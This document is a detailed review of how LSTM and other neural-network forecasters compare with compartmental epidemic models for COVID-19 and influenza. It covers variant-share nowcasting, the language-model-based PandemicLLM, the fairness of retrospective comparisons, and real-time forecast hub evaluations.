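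A forecaster can extend the last known share to the present, but small errors in the growth advantage then cause large errors in the estimated share. If a variant starts at a 5% share and its ratio to the other variants grows by 11.3% a day, its share reaches the correct 45% after 26 days. An estimate of 8% a day would give 27%, and one of 14% would give 60%.

Some sequences arrive sooner than average, but the earliest ones can mislead. *Collaborative estimation and evaluation of SARS-CoV-2 variant nowcasting in the United States* (MacArthur, Robacker and colleagues, 2026) describes a hub where teams estimate each variant's share from a month before the submission date to ten days after it. Data for the last week or two before submission are rarely available. On 19 February 2025, the available sequences from outside California suggested that the share of variant 25A had jumped from below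 25% to 50% in a week, but the complete data later showed a much more gradual rise. In California, the last week with any data had only one sequence, which made the shares of other variants appear to collapse.

Sequencing is also very uneven between states. From September 2024 to mid-June 2025, California supplied 9,220 sequences to the hub's data, while Idaho, Maine and Nebraska supplied one each. If a state has three sequences on a given day, its variant shares can only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1, and multiplying daily cases by these shares would give an LSTM very erratic input. MacArthur and colleagues found that a simple model that pools sequences nationally, and so gives every state the same shares, was hard to beat. Models built for California alone did better than those submitted for all states, possibly because they had more local data and received it sooner. A forecaster in a small state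 might do best with the national shares, even though variants do not take over everywhere at the same time.

Retrospective studies can also use variant names that did not exist on the forecast date. In April 2025, scientists split 25B from an older group, 24D, and relabeled some earlier sequences. To avoid hindsight, MacArthur and colleagues label all sequences, including those that arrive later, with the classification in use on the forecast date. Osthus and colleagues used labels from September 2023 for forecasts that start in June 2020, so their networks could receive a separate series for a variant before anyone had named it.

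### Two variants in a compartmental model

A compartmental model can use the variant mix by giving each variant its own infected compartment and transmission rate:

$$\frac{dI_1}{dt} = \frac{\beta_1 S I_1}{N} - \gamma I_1, \qquad \frac{dI_2}{dt} = \frac{\beta_2 S I_2}{N} - \gamma I_2$$

Both variants infect people from the same susceptible compartment. If nearly everyone is susceptible and $\gamma$ is 0.1, the growth rates in the example correspond to $\beta_1 = 0.07$ and $\beta_2 = 0.18$, or reproduction numbers of 0.7 and 1.8. A single-strain model fitted to the totals from day 7 to day 14 would have a $\beta$ of about 0.084 and predict that cases keep falling. The two-strain model predicts the wave with both transmission rates constant, because the faster variant causes a growing share of infections.

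This requires an estimate of $\beta_2$ while the new variant is still rare. *Effect of vaccination against COVID-19 spreading* (Sugawara, 2021) reports that the first data on a more contagious variant are enough to make this estimate. The compartmental model's equations specify how a variant's rising share affects case counts, whereas an LSTM has to learn this from examples, and there are none before the first takeover.

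But early growth doesn't show why a variant is spreading. It may pass more easily between people, or it may infect people who are immune to the old variant. To represent differences in immunity, the model needs a separate susceptible population for each variant. Suppose the new variant has a $\beta$ of 0.3 and can infect 60% of the population, or a $\beta$ of 0.225 and can infect 80%. Infections initially grow by 8% a day either way, since 0.3 × 0.6 and 0.225 × 0.8 both equal 0.18. The number of infected people peaks when new infections per infected person fall to the recovery rate. This happens after about 27% of the population has caught the variant in the first case and about 36% in the second, so the second wave lasts longer and infects more people. Forecasts for the next week or two would be almost the same, but the forecast peaks would differ considerably.

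*Optimizing Global Genomic Surveillance for Early Detection of Emerging SARS-CoV-2 Variants* (2025) shows what a fuller version requires. Its model tracks Delta, two forms of Omicron and all other strains from September 2021 to March 2022, and includes air travel and vaccination. It also represents surveillance in two steps, with tests detecting a fraction of infections and laboratories sequencing a fraction of those cases. The researchers fitted the model to cases, deaths, variant shares and the inferred origins of sequences, using more than 300,000 hours of processor time. They built it to study how countries should organise sequencing, and a weekly forecast would need a model that uses much less processor time.

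### Describing a variant in words

Health agencies often publish a description of a new variant before forecasters have enough data to train a network on it. PandemicLLM, a forecasting system based on Meta's language model LLaMA 2, can take such descriptions as input. Du, Zhao and colleagues introduced it in a 2024 preprint, *Advancing Real-time Pandemic Forecasting Using Large Language Models*, and published a later version in *Nature Computational Science* in 2025. For each state, the system receives a text of about 300 words covering the state's population and health system, vaccination, current restrictions, recent changes in variant shares, and how infectious, severe and resistant to immunity the main variant is. A GRU, a simpler relative of the LSTM, converts recent hospitalisation rates into a form the language model can process.

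PandemicLLM predicts the trend in hospitalisations rather than case counts, choosing one of five categories from a substantial decrease to a substantial increase. In a 16-week test from September 2022, the largest version was correct 57% of the time one week ahead and 49% three weeks ahead, compared with 42% and 36% for an LSTM. The LSTM received neither variant nor policy information, so the comparison can't show how much of the difference came from that data and how much from the language model.

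A test on the BQ.1 variant is more informative. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) published its first report on BQ.1's properties on 27 October 2022, and Du, Zhao and colleagues added the description and the latest variant shares to the input the same week, without retraining the model. Including variant information improved the mid-sized version's three-week forecasts by 28.2% on a score that penalises predictions more heavily the further they are from the true category. The smaller version improved less. These results cover a single variant over a few weeks, and BQ.1 was a descendant of Omicron, which the training data already included.

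In a harder test of PandemicLLM, Lu, Zeng and colleagues (*EpiEvolve*, 2026) trained it on data up to May 2021 and then left it unchanged for 81 weeks, which spanned five variant periods. Its accuracy was 59% in the Delta period and 71% in the first Omicron period, but fell to 43% when the BA.5 variant was dominant, even though its input included the name of the current variant. After a change of variant, it took five weeks to return to its usual accuracy for the new period. Updating the network's weights as outcomes arrived did not shorten this delay.

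EpiEvolve, the system that Lu and colleagues propose, uses variant data to determine which past forecasts are relevant. It stores earlier forecasts with their outcomes and adds the most similar ones to the language model's input. When a new variant becomes dominant, or errors rise sharply, it halves the weight of examples from before the change. It also turns recurring errors into short written rules. Together these features cut the recovery time to two weeks and raised average accuracy from 56% to 63%, although accuracy in the BA.5 period was still only 56%.

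## Have LSTMs beaten compartmental models on the same outbreaks?

In most published comparisons, an LSTM forecast the same outbreak more accurately than a compartmental model, but few of these comparisons were fair. Some researchers ran their LSTM after the outbreak and compared it with forecasts that other teams had submitted in advance. Others gave the compartmental model a single transmission rate for an epidemic with several waves. In one of the fairer comparisons, on weekly cases in Thailand, the LSTM was only slightly more accurate.

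### COVID-LSTM in US counties

Lucas and colleagues tested COVID-LSTM on the counties of the 48 contiguous states from 31 October 2020 to 20 February 2021. These 17 weeks cover the steep rise of late 2020, the peak around the holidays and the decline that followed. They compared it with models from the COVID-19 Forecast Hub, including two compartmental models, UMass-MechBayes and an SEIR model from Google and Harvard that uses machine learning to update its rates. The table shows the MAE in weekly cases per county for the models with broad coverage.

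| Model | 1 week | 2 weeks | 3 weeks | 4 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-LSTM | 87 | 111 | 121 | 133 |
| Google-Harvard (SEIR) | 136 | 201 | 260 | 321 |
| Facebook recurrent network | 98 | 157 | 192 | 213 |
| Hub ensemble | 79 | 122 | 155 | 183 |
| Persistence baseline | 91 | 140 | 180 | 215 |

COVID-LSTM's error was 36% lower than the Google-Harvard model's at one week and 59% lower at four weeks. But the Google-Harvard model did worse than persistence at every horizon, so it was a weak baseline. COVID-LSTM's error was only 4% lower than that of persistence at one week, but 38% lower at four weeks. The ensemble was the most accurate at one week, and COVID-LSTM was the most accurate at the other three horizons.

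UMass-MechBayes had an MAE of 458 cases at one week and 1,307 at four, five to ten times as high as COVID-LSTM's. But its MAE is averaged over only the 485 to 490 counties, out of roughly 3,100, for which its team published forecasts. Since MAE is measured in cases, a model that covers mostly large counties can have a far higher MAE than an equally accurate model that covers every county.

The percentage errors for the 50 most populous counties allow a better comparison:

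| Model | 1 week | 2 weeks | 3 weeks | 4 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-LSTM | 22% | 29% | 36% | 38% |
| UMass-MechBayes (SEIRD) | 25% | 38% | 54% | 63% |
| Google-Harvard (SEIR) | 29% | 49% | 67% | 71% |
| Hub ensemble | 20% | 32% | 43% | 43% |
| Persistence baseline | 23% | 38% | 51% | 51% |

UMass-MechBayes was about as accurate as COVID-LSTM at one week but much less accurate at four. Both compartmental models again did worse than persistence at every horizon, though UMass-MechBayes was only barely worse at two weeks. Lucas and colleagues chose them as consistently accurate models for county cases, but the evaluation they cite scored forecasts of deaths, so better compartmental models for county cases may have existed.

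The timing also favoured COVID-LSTM. Its rivals submitted their forecasts before the outcomes were known, while Lucas and colleagues ran theirs afterwards. They trained the network only on data from before each forecast date, but any corrections made to those data after that date would have helped it. They also knew the general course of that winter's epidemic when they designed the network.

Facebook's network gives a rough idea of how a similar model did without hindsight. Lucas and colleagues describe it as the competing model most like their own, a recurrent network that uses cases, deaths, mobility and local policies. Its real-time forecasts were worse than persistence one to three weeks ahead and less than 1% better four weeks ahead. The two networks differ in design and inputs, so hindsight may not explain the whole gap in their performance.

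COVID-LSTM's advantage over the ensemble was largest at long horizons, apparently because it adjusted faster to changes in the trend. When Lucas and colleagues added up the county forecasts to get national totals, the one-week forecasts from both COVID-LSTM and the ensemble were too low while cases rose and too high while they fell. At four weeks the ensemble still had this bias, but COVID-LSTM had less of it. The test included only one national peak, so it is hard to know whether COVID-LSTM would do as well around another. The percentage error of Du and colleagues' LSTM, tested over a full year of US state data, rose much more steeply with the horizon than COVID-LSTM's.

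### Hospital admissions during Delta and Omicron

A later model from the same research group predicts hospital admissions, partly because home testing had made case counts less reliable. *Integrating Spatiotemporal Features in LSTM for Spatially Informed COVID-19 Hospitalization Forecasting* (Wang, Ngo and colleagues, 2025) forecasts daily admissions in every state for the next 28 days. Its network has two branches, one for the past 7 days and one for the past 28, and learns how much weight to give the shorter one. The inputs are cases, admissions, and an average of admission rates in other states, weighted by Facebook's Social Connectedness Index. The forecast for each day is the median of 15 networks' predictions.

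Wang, Ngo and colleagues tested it on 15 weekly forecast dates during the Delta wave of 2021 and 10 during the Omicron wave that winter. The errors are in daily admissions per state, averaged over the 28 days.

| Model | Delta: MAE | Delta: WIS | Omicron: MAE | Omicron: WIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 44 | 29 | 66 | 45 |
| Hub ensemble, all models equal | 50 | 33 | 108 | 71 |
| Hub ensemble, best past models only | 72 | 48 | 133 | 91 |
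| Persistence baseline | 57 | 38 | 132 | 89 |

The LSTM came first in both waves, and its 95% ranges contained 90% of outcomes, compared with 69% for the better ensemble. But the study didn't score any compartmental model on its own. Of the 17 Hub models that forecast admissions, seven were compartmental, and at least three of those contributed to both ensembles. The LSTM therefore beat a mixture of models, and the best compartmental model in that mixture could have done better or worse than the ensemble.

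The choice of target gave the LSTM a further advantage. Wang, Ngo and colleagues scored every model against a seven-day average of admissions, which they consider closer to reality than the daily reports. Their network had trained on this average, while the Hub's teams had forecast the unsmoothed daily counts. A Hub model that correctly predicted a weekend dip would have scored worse for it. If the average was trailing, most of the data behind the first few targets was already known on the forecast date. This could explain much of the Delta result, in which the LSTM's lead was largest in the first two weeks and marginal after that.

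Smoothing is a less likely explanation for the Omicron result. On day 23 of the forecast horizon, the LSTM's error was smaller than the better ensemble's by 64 admissions per state. Most of this advantage came around the peak, when the Hub's models predicted too many admissions and the LSTM correctly predicted that admissions were about to fall. The ensemble was more accurate on two forecast dates in December, while admissions were climbing, and on one in February.

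This result also depended on leaving out an input that had looked useful. Wang, Ngo and colleagues tried a version that added case rates in socially connected states. Its MAE in the Omicron wave was 127, worse than the better ensemble's 108. Until 27 December, however, it had done about as well as the final version or slightly better, so a team working in real time could easily have kept the extra series and then made less accurate forecasts than the ensemble in January.

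### Google's forecasts for Japan

In November 2020, Google began publishing 28-day forecasts for Japanese prefectures, using an SEIR-based model with the same design as its US model. The dashboard did not keep old forecasts, so Rashed and Hirata saved copies and compared them with forecasts from their own LSTM over seven 28-day periods between 17 November 2020 and 7 January 2021. The table shows the average percentage error in daily cases.

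| | Tokyo | Aichi | Osaka | Hyogo | Kyoto | Fukuoka |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 23% | 17% | 16% | 26% | 42% | 39% |
| Google | 56% | 47% | 92% | 99% | 62% | 52% |

The LSTM won 41 of the 42 comparisons, which cover six prefectures over seven periods, and tied the other. However, all seven periods fall within the same 52 days, so they overlap heavily and repeat much of the same test. A single bad forecast can also dominate an average. In Tokyo, Google's error was 194% in the last period but averaged 33% over the other six, compared with 22% for the LSTM.

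The LSTM also appears to have used data from after the forecast date. It predicts the next day's cases from seven days of mobility, temperature, humidity and recorded cases. To cover 28 days, Rashed and Hirata repeat this step, moving the window forward one day each time. In their formula, the window always contains recorded values, even after it moves into the test period.

Suppose both models forecast cases for 1 to 28 December. Google's forecast for 28 December has to rely on data from November. According to the printed formula, the LSTM's forecast for that day uses the mobility, weather and cases recorded from 21 to 27 December, so the LSTM is making 28 separate one-day-ahead forecasts.

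Rashed and Hirata expect errors to accumulate towards the end of each period, which would happen if the network's own predictions replaced the recorded cases in the window. It is therefore not entirely clear whether the network used recorded or predicted cases. But the network predicts only cases, and they describe no source for future mobility and weather except the records. Google's forecasts could not have used those future records, so the comparison is unfair whichever way Rashed and Hirata handled the cases.

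The LSTM might have done well without this advantage. Rashed and Hirata's 14-day forecasts for the Alpha wave, which used no later data, had average errors of about 20% to 40% across the same six prefectures, compared with an average of 27% in the table. This is weak evidence, because the later test had a shorter horizon and covered different months.

### One team, both models

*Accuracy of COVID-19 Prediction Modeling Techniques* (Thammawijaya and Suphanchaimat, 2024) compared an SEIR model, an LSTM and ARIMA on the same weekly case counts from Thailand and the same forecast dates. ARIMA is a classical statistical model that predicts a series from its own recent values and recent forecast errors. The researchers started all three models with 52 weeks of data from 2020, then added one week at a time, updating the models and forecasting again, until the end of June 2021. The table shows the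 MAPE.

| Model | 1 week | 2 weeks | 4 weeks | 8 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 19.7% | 29.0% | 47.8% | 75.0% |
| SEIR | 21.1% | 32.4% | 49.8% | 78.7% |
| ARIMA | 22.5% | 30.9% | 53.6% | 84.9% |

The LSTM had the lowest percentage error at every horizon, including when Thammawijaya and Suphanchaimat scored greater Bangkok and the other provinces separately. But it beat the SEIR model by only 1.5 to 3.7 percentage points, on at most 26 test weeks. The network has two layers of 50 units, or about 30,700 parameters, and the first year of data provides at most 48 training examples. With so little data, different random starting weights could plausibly change the ranking. The LSTM's MAE was lower for two-week forecasts than for one-week forecasts (2,111 cases against 2,224), which suggests these averages are noisy.

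The SEIR model was a reasonable baseline. Its transmission rate came from estimates of the current reproduction number. Whenever the average error over the latest four weeks exceeded 30%, the researchers also adjusted the model's starting values, with approval from an epidemiologist and an infectious disease expert. Health agencies make similar adjustments. But because the study was retrospective, the experts could already have known how the outbreak continued, so the adjustments may have given the SEIR model an advantage.

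The study has no persistence baseline. One would have been useful because Thammawijaya and Suphanchaimat noticed that the predictions changed more slowly than the actual numbers, and forecasts that lag in this way can be hard to distinguish from repeating the latest count. During the test period, Thailand's weekly cases rose from below 1,000 to more than 10,000 within a few months, and all three models had errors of around 50% four weeks ahead.

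Ma, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Model-based analysis of the incidence trends and transmission dynamics of COVID-19*, also used a compartmental model with a changing transmission rate to study the 2022 Omicron outbreaks in Shanghai, Chengdu, Sanya and Beihai. Their model has nine compartments, including separate ones for people in quarantine and in hospital. The transmission rate is constant until one date, then falls exponentially, and after a second date it falls at a different speed. They found both dates by looking for bends in the case curve.

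The LSTM was more accurate in most cases, but each city's test lasted only seven days. Ma and colleagues estimated that the reproduction number had dropped below 1 in all four cities before the test began, so the models had to predict only how quickly the outbreaks would keep shrinking. The LSTM also had very little training data, with 61 days in Shanghai and 21 in Chengdu. These results are therefore weak evidence of how the two models would compare when an outbreak is growing.

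### A fixed transmission rate

Several comparisons used a much weaker compartmental model. Mazhar and Ullah (2025), in *On the Effectiveness of Data-Driven Models in Forecasting Dynamics*, compared an LSTM and a convolutional neural network (CNN), which looks for short patterns in a series, with SIR, SIRD, SEIR and SEIRD models, where D is a compartment for people who have died. They also tested their own compartmental model, SIPRD, which uses a different formula for new infections. They fitted the models to 600 days of data from Afghanistan, Iran and Iraq, and forecast the next 100 days. A second test used 944 days of data to forecast 405 days.

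All five compartmental models had fixed parameters, which severely limited them over 600 days. With a constant $\beta$, an SIR epidemic that starts to decline never grows again, because the number of susceptible people can only fall. The model can therefore produce only one of the several waves that a real epidemic can have in almost two years. Adding an exposed or death compartment does not change this.

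Mazhar and Ullah dropped the four standard models, which fitted past data poorly, so only SIPRD and the two networks made forecasts. They judged SIPRD's forecasts from graphs, and their table of errors covers only the two networks, so it doesn't show how far the LSTM was ahead of any compartmental model.

The errors in that table are also very small. For Iran, the LSTM's MAE is 809 cases and its MAPE is 0.0107%. Dividing the MAE by the MAPE gives an average of about 7.6 million cases, which must be a cumulative total. Percentage errors on cumulative totals are usually small, but 0.01% is implausibly accurate for a forecast of 100 or 405 days. The network probably received each day's recorded total before predicting the next day's.

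A similarly lopsided result comes from the first weeks of the pandemic. Vadyala and Betgeri (2020), in *Prediction of the Number of COVID-19 Confirmed Cases Based on K-Means-LSTM*, combined an LSTM with a method for finding past days that resemble the day to be forecast. In Louisiana, its root mean squared error was 601 cases, compared with 3,616 for an SEIR model. These errors probably refer to cumulative totals, because the state averaged only about 610 new cases a day in the six weeks after its first case, reaching 25,739 by 20 April 2020. If the errors refer to daily cases, the SEIR model's was about six times the average count, and even the LSTM's was about as large as the count. Either way, the comparison covers only a few weeks in one state.

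### When the compartmental model wins

Wang, Maddix and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging Physics-based and Data-driven modeling for Learning Dynamical Systems*, found that an LSTM did clearly worse than compartmental modelling. They forecast cumulative infections, recoveries and deaths in US states seven days ahead, using data from April to September 2020. They tested six neural networks, including an encoder–decoder LSTM, against two compartmental models, SuEIR and ST-SuEIR. SuEIR is an existing model with a compartment for unreported cases. ST-SuEIR is their extension of it, in which $\beta$ can rise or fall in straight-line segments and infections can spread between neighbouring states.

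The table shows the MAE for cumulative infections. Using a cumulative total as the target shrinks percentage errors, but does not by itself shrink absolute errors.

| Test week in 2020 | LSTM | SuEIR | ST-SuEIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13–19 July | 5,172 | 1,746 | 818 |
| 23–29 August | 781 | 639 | 514 |
| 6–12 September | 728 | 888 | 600 |

ST-SuEIR had the lowest error for infections in all three weeks, although the LSTM was slightly better for deaths each time. The table also shows how much the comparison depends on which compartmental model is used. In July, the extension cut SuEIR's error by more than half. In September, the LSTM had a lower error than SuEIR, so a study that compared only those two could have concluded that the LSTM was better.

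The LSTM's error was more than six times that of ST-SuEIR in July, but only about 20% higher in September. One plausible reason is that the LSTM had just three months of data to learn from in July. A compartmental model needs less data because its equations already specify how an epidemic grows. Mazhar and Ullah also consider compartmental models more useful at the start of an outbreak, before there is enough data to train a network. However, three test weeks are too few to confirm a trend, and July may have been harder to forecast.

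### How fair were the comparisons overall?

The table lists the conditions under which each LSTM competed. It omits the study of hospital admissions, which had no individual compartmental rival.

| Comparison | Compartmental $\beta$ | Length of test | Persistence included? | Lower error for cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lucas and colleagues | Changes over time | 17 weeks | Yes | LSTM |
| Rashed and Hirata | Changes over time | 52 days | No | LSTM, probably with later data |
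| Thammawijaya and Suphanchaimat | Updated from $R_t$ | 26 weeks | No | LSTM, narrowly |
| Ma and colleagues | Falls in stages | 7 days in each of four cities | No | LSTM in most cases |
| Mazhar and Ullah | Fixed | 100 and 405 days | No | LSTM, judged from graphs |
| Wang, Maddix and colleagues | Changes over time (ST-SuEIR) | Three separate weeks | No | Compartmental model |

A fixed transmission rate $\beta$ cannot explain all of the LSTMs' wins, since most of the compartmental models they were compared with let the rate change. But a changing rate does not guarantee accurate forecasts. Only Lucas and colleagues' comparison includes a persistence baseline, which repeats last week's count as the forecast, and both compartmental models were less accurate than that baseline. The LSTM's one-week error was more than a third lower than the Google-Harvard model's, but the baseline achieved most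 of that reduction too.

The tests also covered few waves. The US county test produced thousands of forecasts over 17 weeks, but most counties went through the same winter wave at roughly the same time. If a model's assumptions happen to suit that wave, it scores well in thousands of counties. The Thai test lasted longer but followed only one country.

Published results may also overstate the performance of whichever model a team is proposing. *A Study of Data-driven Methods for Adaptive Forecasting of COVID-19 Cases* (2023) reviews studies that compared LSTMs with simpler recurrent networks, decision trees and ARIMA, and the LSTM won in all of them. It cites one further study in which another type of neural network came first. The LSTM's consistent wins are surprising, given how close the three Thai models were. Researchers who find that their LSTM loses can keep adjusting it, compare it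 with a different model or publish nothing, and nobody knows how often this happens.

In some published comparisons, LSTMs tied or lost. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Predicting and analyzing the COVID-19 epidemic in China*, found no statistically significant difference between an LSTM, a modified SEIRD model and a regression model that allows for geographical differences. All three were very accurate, which left little room for any of them to do better than the others. The SEIRD model's error for China was at or below 1% from mid-February 2020. For dengue in Sri Lanka, *An explainable covariate compartmental model for predicting the spatio-temporal patterns of dengue* reports that a hybrid of SEIR and LSTM was slightly better than an LSTM alone for part of the test year, but both did poorly on sudden surges.

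In the dengue study, the model that the researchers were proposing again performed best, as it did in the studies that proposed COVID-LSTM, the Japanese LSTM, the Louisiana LSTM and ST-SuEIR. Thammawijaya and Suphanchaimat, who were not proposing a new model, found only a small difference. Public forecast hubs remove some of the bias toward researchers' own models, because teams must submit forecasts in advance and poor forecasts stay on record.

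## How do both kinds do when forecasts are made in real time?

A forecast hub collects forecasts from many teams before anyone knows the outcome. Each week, a team uploads a file with a median and a set of ranges for every place and horizon it covers. The hub keeps the dated file, combines the submissions into an ensemble and shares the results with a health agency. Once the outcomes are known, the organisers score every model in the same way against the same data. More than 50 research groups contributed to the COVID-19 Forecast Hub, according to *Auditing the fairness of the US COVID-19 forecast hub's case prediction models*, and their models included both deep learning and compartmental models.

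Teams can skip weeks or places, so a simple average would reward a team for sitting out a surge. Suppose the persistence baseline has a WIS of 50 in quiet weeks and 500 in surge weeks, with equal numbers of each. A team that submits only in quiet weeks and scores 45 looks far better than the baseline's average of 275, but it was only 10% better in the weeks they share. The Hub's evaluations therefore compare each pair of models on the forecasts that both made:

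$$\theta_i = \left(\prod_{j=1}^{M} \frac{S_{ij}}{S_{ji}}\right)^{1/M}, \qquad \text{relative WIS}_i = \frac{\theta_i}{\theta_{\text{baseline}}}$$

Here $M$ is the number of models and $S_{ij}$ is model $i$'s average WIS on the forecasts it shares with model $j$. If the team and the baseline are the only two models, the team's relative WIS is 45/50, or 0.9.

Hub results are stronger evidence than a retrospective test because teams cannot benefit from hindsight or corrected data. They also cannot choose a weak model for comparison, since the organisers put every model in the same table as the baseline.

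A hub doesn't isolate the effect of model type, though, because entries can also differ in their data and tuning, and some teams changed their methods over time. Lopez and colleagues say the teams' descriptions were too brief to show which features made a model accurate.

### Why the target moved to hospital admissions

The CDC began posting COVID-19 case forecasts in August 2020 and stopped in December 2021, after repeated surges in which too many outcomes fell outside the forecast ranges. Cases are hard to forecast partly because they are among the first figures to change when transmission changes. Rising cases can warn forecasters that deaths and hospital admissions may rise, but routine surveillance provides no similar warning for cases. Home testing later also made reported cases a less reliable measure of infections.

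Influenza forecasters changed their target for other reasons. FluSight, the CDC's annual influenza forecasting challenge, began in the 2013–14 season by forecasting influenza-like illness, the share of outpatient visits for flu-like symptoms. The pandemic changed when people went to the doctor, and COVID-19 caused many of the same symptoms, so in 2021–22 FluSight switched to weekly hospital admissions with laboratory-confirmed influenza. Mathis, Webber and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons*, add that admissions may be more directly useful for planning. The admission counts were also fairly stable. In 2021–22, 94% of revisions changed a state's weekly count by fewer than ten.

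The disadvantage was a short history, which is a particular problem for LSTMs. Hospitals did not have to report influenza admissions until 2 February 2022. Even for the 2024–25 season, forecasters effectively had only two normal seasons to train on, according to *Forecasting Season 2024/25 Summary* (Shemetov and Weber, 2025).

### COVID-19 cases

Lopez and colleagues evaluated 9.7 million case forecasts that 24 teams submitted between July 2020 and December 2021. Only 7 of 22 models had a lower weighted interval score than the persistence baseline at the state level, and 11 did at the national level. Six models beat the baseline at both levels, including Columbia University's CU-select, a compartmental model, and Microsoft's DeepSTIA, a neural network.

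LNQ-ens1 was the most accurate model by most measures. It combined three machine-learning models, using weights that its team set by hand every week. The team stopped submitting forecasts in June 2021, so the model was not tested on the Delta or Omicron waves. Lopez and colleagues could not tell whether its success came from one of the three models, from the data or from the hand weighting.

Most models' forecasts were overconfident. Only LNQ-ens1 had 95% ranges that contained at least 90% of outcomes at every geographic level, and the worst model's ranges contained 23%. WIS and coverage were worse four weeks ahead than one week ahead. Relative to the baseline, most models also did worse in small counties than in large ones.

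Lopez and colleagues classified each week in each state as increasing if the reproduction number, $R_t$, was at least 90% likely to be above 1, and as decreasing if it was at least 90% likely to be below 1. Most models did worst while cases were rising, when they generally predicted too few, and next worst while cases were falling, when they generally predicted too many. Teams also tended to predict a rise too late. Forecasts of a clear increase were most common for weeks that turned out to be the peak.

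The persistence baseline's median is also wrong in a surge, but the baseline still scored better than most models in these phases because its ranges were wider. A model that correctly predicts a rise but gives too narrow a range for its speed can therefore score worse than one that always predicts a flat line.

The ensemble had the same problem when cases were surging. In November 2020, as the winter wave began, its 95% ranges contained fewer than half of the outcomes, even one week ahead. In the last forecasts the CDC posted, as Omicron spread in December 2021, reported cases fell outside the ranges in most places at every horizon. Data corrections don't seem to explain these results, which hardly changed when Lopez and colleagues left out the weeks with revised counts.

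### COVID-19 deaths

Deaths were easier to forecast than cases. *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality* (Cramer, Ray and colleagues, 2022) compared 28 models over 79 weeks from April 2020 to October 2021, and 18 of them beat the baseline. Nearly all used reported cases as an input. The table shows some of the results for US states, averaged over horizons of one to four weeks.

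| Model | Kind | Relative WIS | Outcomes inside 95% ranges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hub ensemble | Median of all eligible models | 0.61 | 90% |
| UMass-MechBayes | Compartmental | 0.63 | 93% |
| GT-DeepCOVID | Neural network | 0.75 | 84% |
| CMU-TimeSeries | Statistical | 0.78 | 77% |
| IHME-SEIR | Compartmental | 0.79 | 59% |
| Persistence baseline | Repeats the latest count | 1.00 | 88% |
| UCLA-SuEIR | Compartmental | 1.37 | 31% |

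Compartmental models ranked near both ends of the table, so they differed more from one another than they did as a group from the neural network. Cramer and colleagues also found both mechanistic models, which represent how a disease spreads, and mostly data-driven models among the top performers. Extra data did not guarantee accuracy, and three of the seven best individual models used only counts of cases, admissions and deaths.

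A model's rank also depends heavily on the target. UMass-MechBayes was the best individual model for deaths but did worse than persistence on county cases. SuEIR beat an LSTM in two of three retrospective tests on infections, but its real-time death forecasts were much worse than the baseline's.

Four-week forecasts of deaths had about 76% more error than one-week forecasts, after adjusting for their difficulty. The baseline's error grew even faster, with its average weighted interval score (WIS) rising from 35.8 to 70.1, so 11 models beat it one week ahead and 19 beat it four weeks ahead. For the two teams that forecast 20 weeks ahead for every state, WIS was 2.9 to 4 times as high at 20 weeks as at one week, mainly because they underestimated how much deaths could rise.

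Forecasts of deaths were too low as waves rose and too high as they fell, much like forecasts of cases. Cramer and colleagues examined waves in several states. In North Dakota and Florida, the ensemble's 95% ranges contained fewer than 80% of the outcomes. In Louisiana and Michigan, the ranges contained at least 95% but were so wide that they would have been of limited use for planning.

The ensemble's advantage was its consistency, as it ranked in the top half for more than three-quarters of the outcomes it forecast. Every model was the best at least some of the time, but a health agency would have had to choose which one to trust each week in advance, and the rankings were little help in making that choice.

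### Ten seasons of influenza

FluSight has a much longer record. Hines, Mathis and colleagues (2026) analysed ten seasons of it in *A Decade of CDC FluSight Influenza Forecasting*. The target was influenza-like illness in six seasons (2014–15 to 2019–20) and hospital admissions in four (2021–22 to 2024–25). The researchers sorted the models into types, including statistical, mechanistic, machine-learning and hybrid, and tested whether scores differed between types.

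No type of model was consistently the most accurate. Hines and colleagues compared forecasts of influenza-like illness and found that statistical models generally did better than mechanistic and machine-learning models in the earlier seasons, but they found no consistent difference in the recent ones. The early advantage may not have been large, because ContagionLive's *Flu Forecasting Models Consistently More Accurate Than Historical Baseline Models* describes an earlier comparison of such forecasts that found no substantial difference between statistical and mechanistic models.

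The change of target makes it hard to say why the lead disappeared. The earlier target had a longer history for statistical models to learn from, and the pandemic had disrupted the usual timing of influenza by the time FluSight began to use admissions. Different teams also took part. Hines and colleagues found that teams tended to forecast more accurately the longer they had participated, and this association was statistically significant in four seasons. If experienced teams favour one type of model, some of their skill can look like an advantage of that type.

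Scores varied widely within model types in the first two seasons with the new target. In 2021–22, only 6 of 23 models beat the persistence baseline. A statistical model came first with a relative WIS of 0.74, and PSI-DICE, the best mechanistic model, scored 0.83. None of the models was labeled as artificial intelligence or machine learning (AI/ML). In 2022–23, 12 of 18 models beat the baseline, and two were labeled AI/ML. The table shows selected results for that season.

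| Model | Label | Relative WIS | Relative WIS, log scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| MOBS-GLEAM_FLUH | Mechanistic | 0.61 | 0.66 |
| CMU-TimeSeries | Statistical | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| PSI-DICE | Mechanistic | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| MIGHTE-Nsemble | Ensemble, AI/ML, statistical | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| FluSight ensemble | Ensemble | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| VTSanghani-ExogModel | AI/ML | 0.98 | 1.04 |
| Persistence baseline | Statistical | 1.00 | 1.00 |
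| JHU_IDD-CovidSP | Mechanistic | 1.88 | 0.82 |

Mechanistic models ranked both first and last on the ordinary WIS. But the last-placed model, JHU_IDD-CovidSP, comfortably beat the baseline on the log scale, which measures relative error. This suggests that its poor ordinary score came from a few very large misses in places or weeks with many admissions. Those misses would matter to someone planning national supplies, but a small state might still have found the forecasts useful.

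That season started unusually early. Admissions rose through October and November and peaked at 26,600 a week in early December. In the worst week, the ensemble's 95% ranges contained 29% of outcomes one week ahead and 15% four weeks ahead. Mathis and colleagues found only one model with coverage above 80% between October and January, called "humanjudgment", which submitted too few forecasts for the main ranking.

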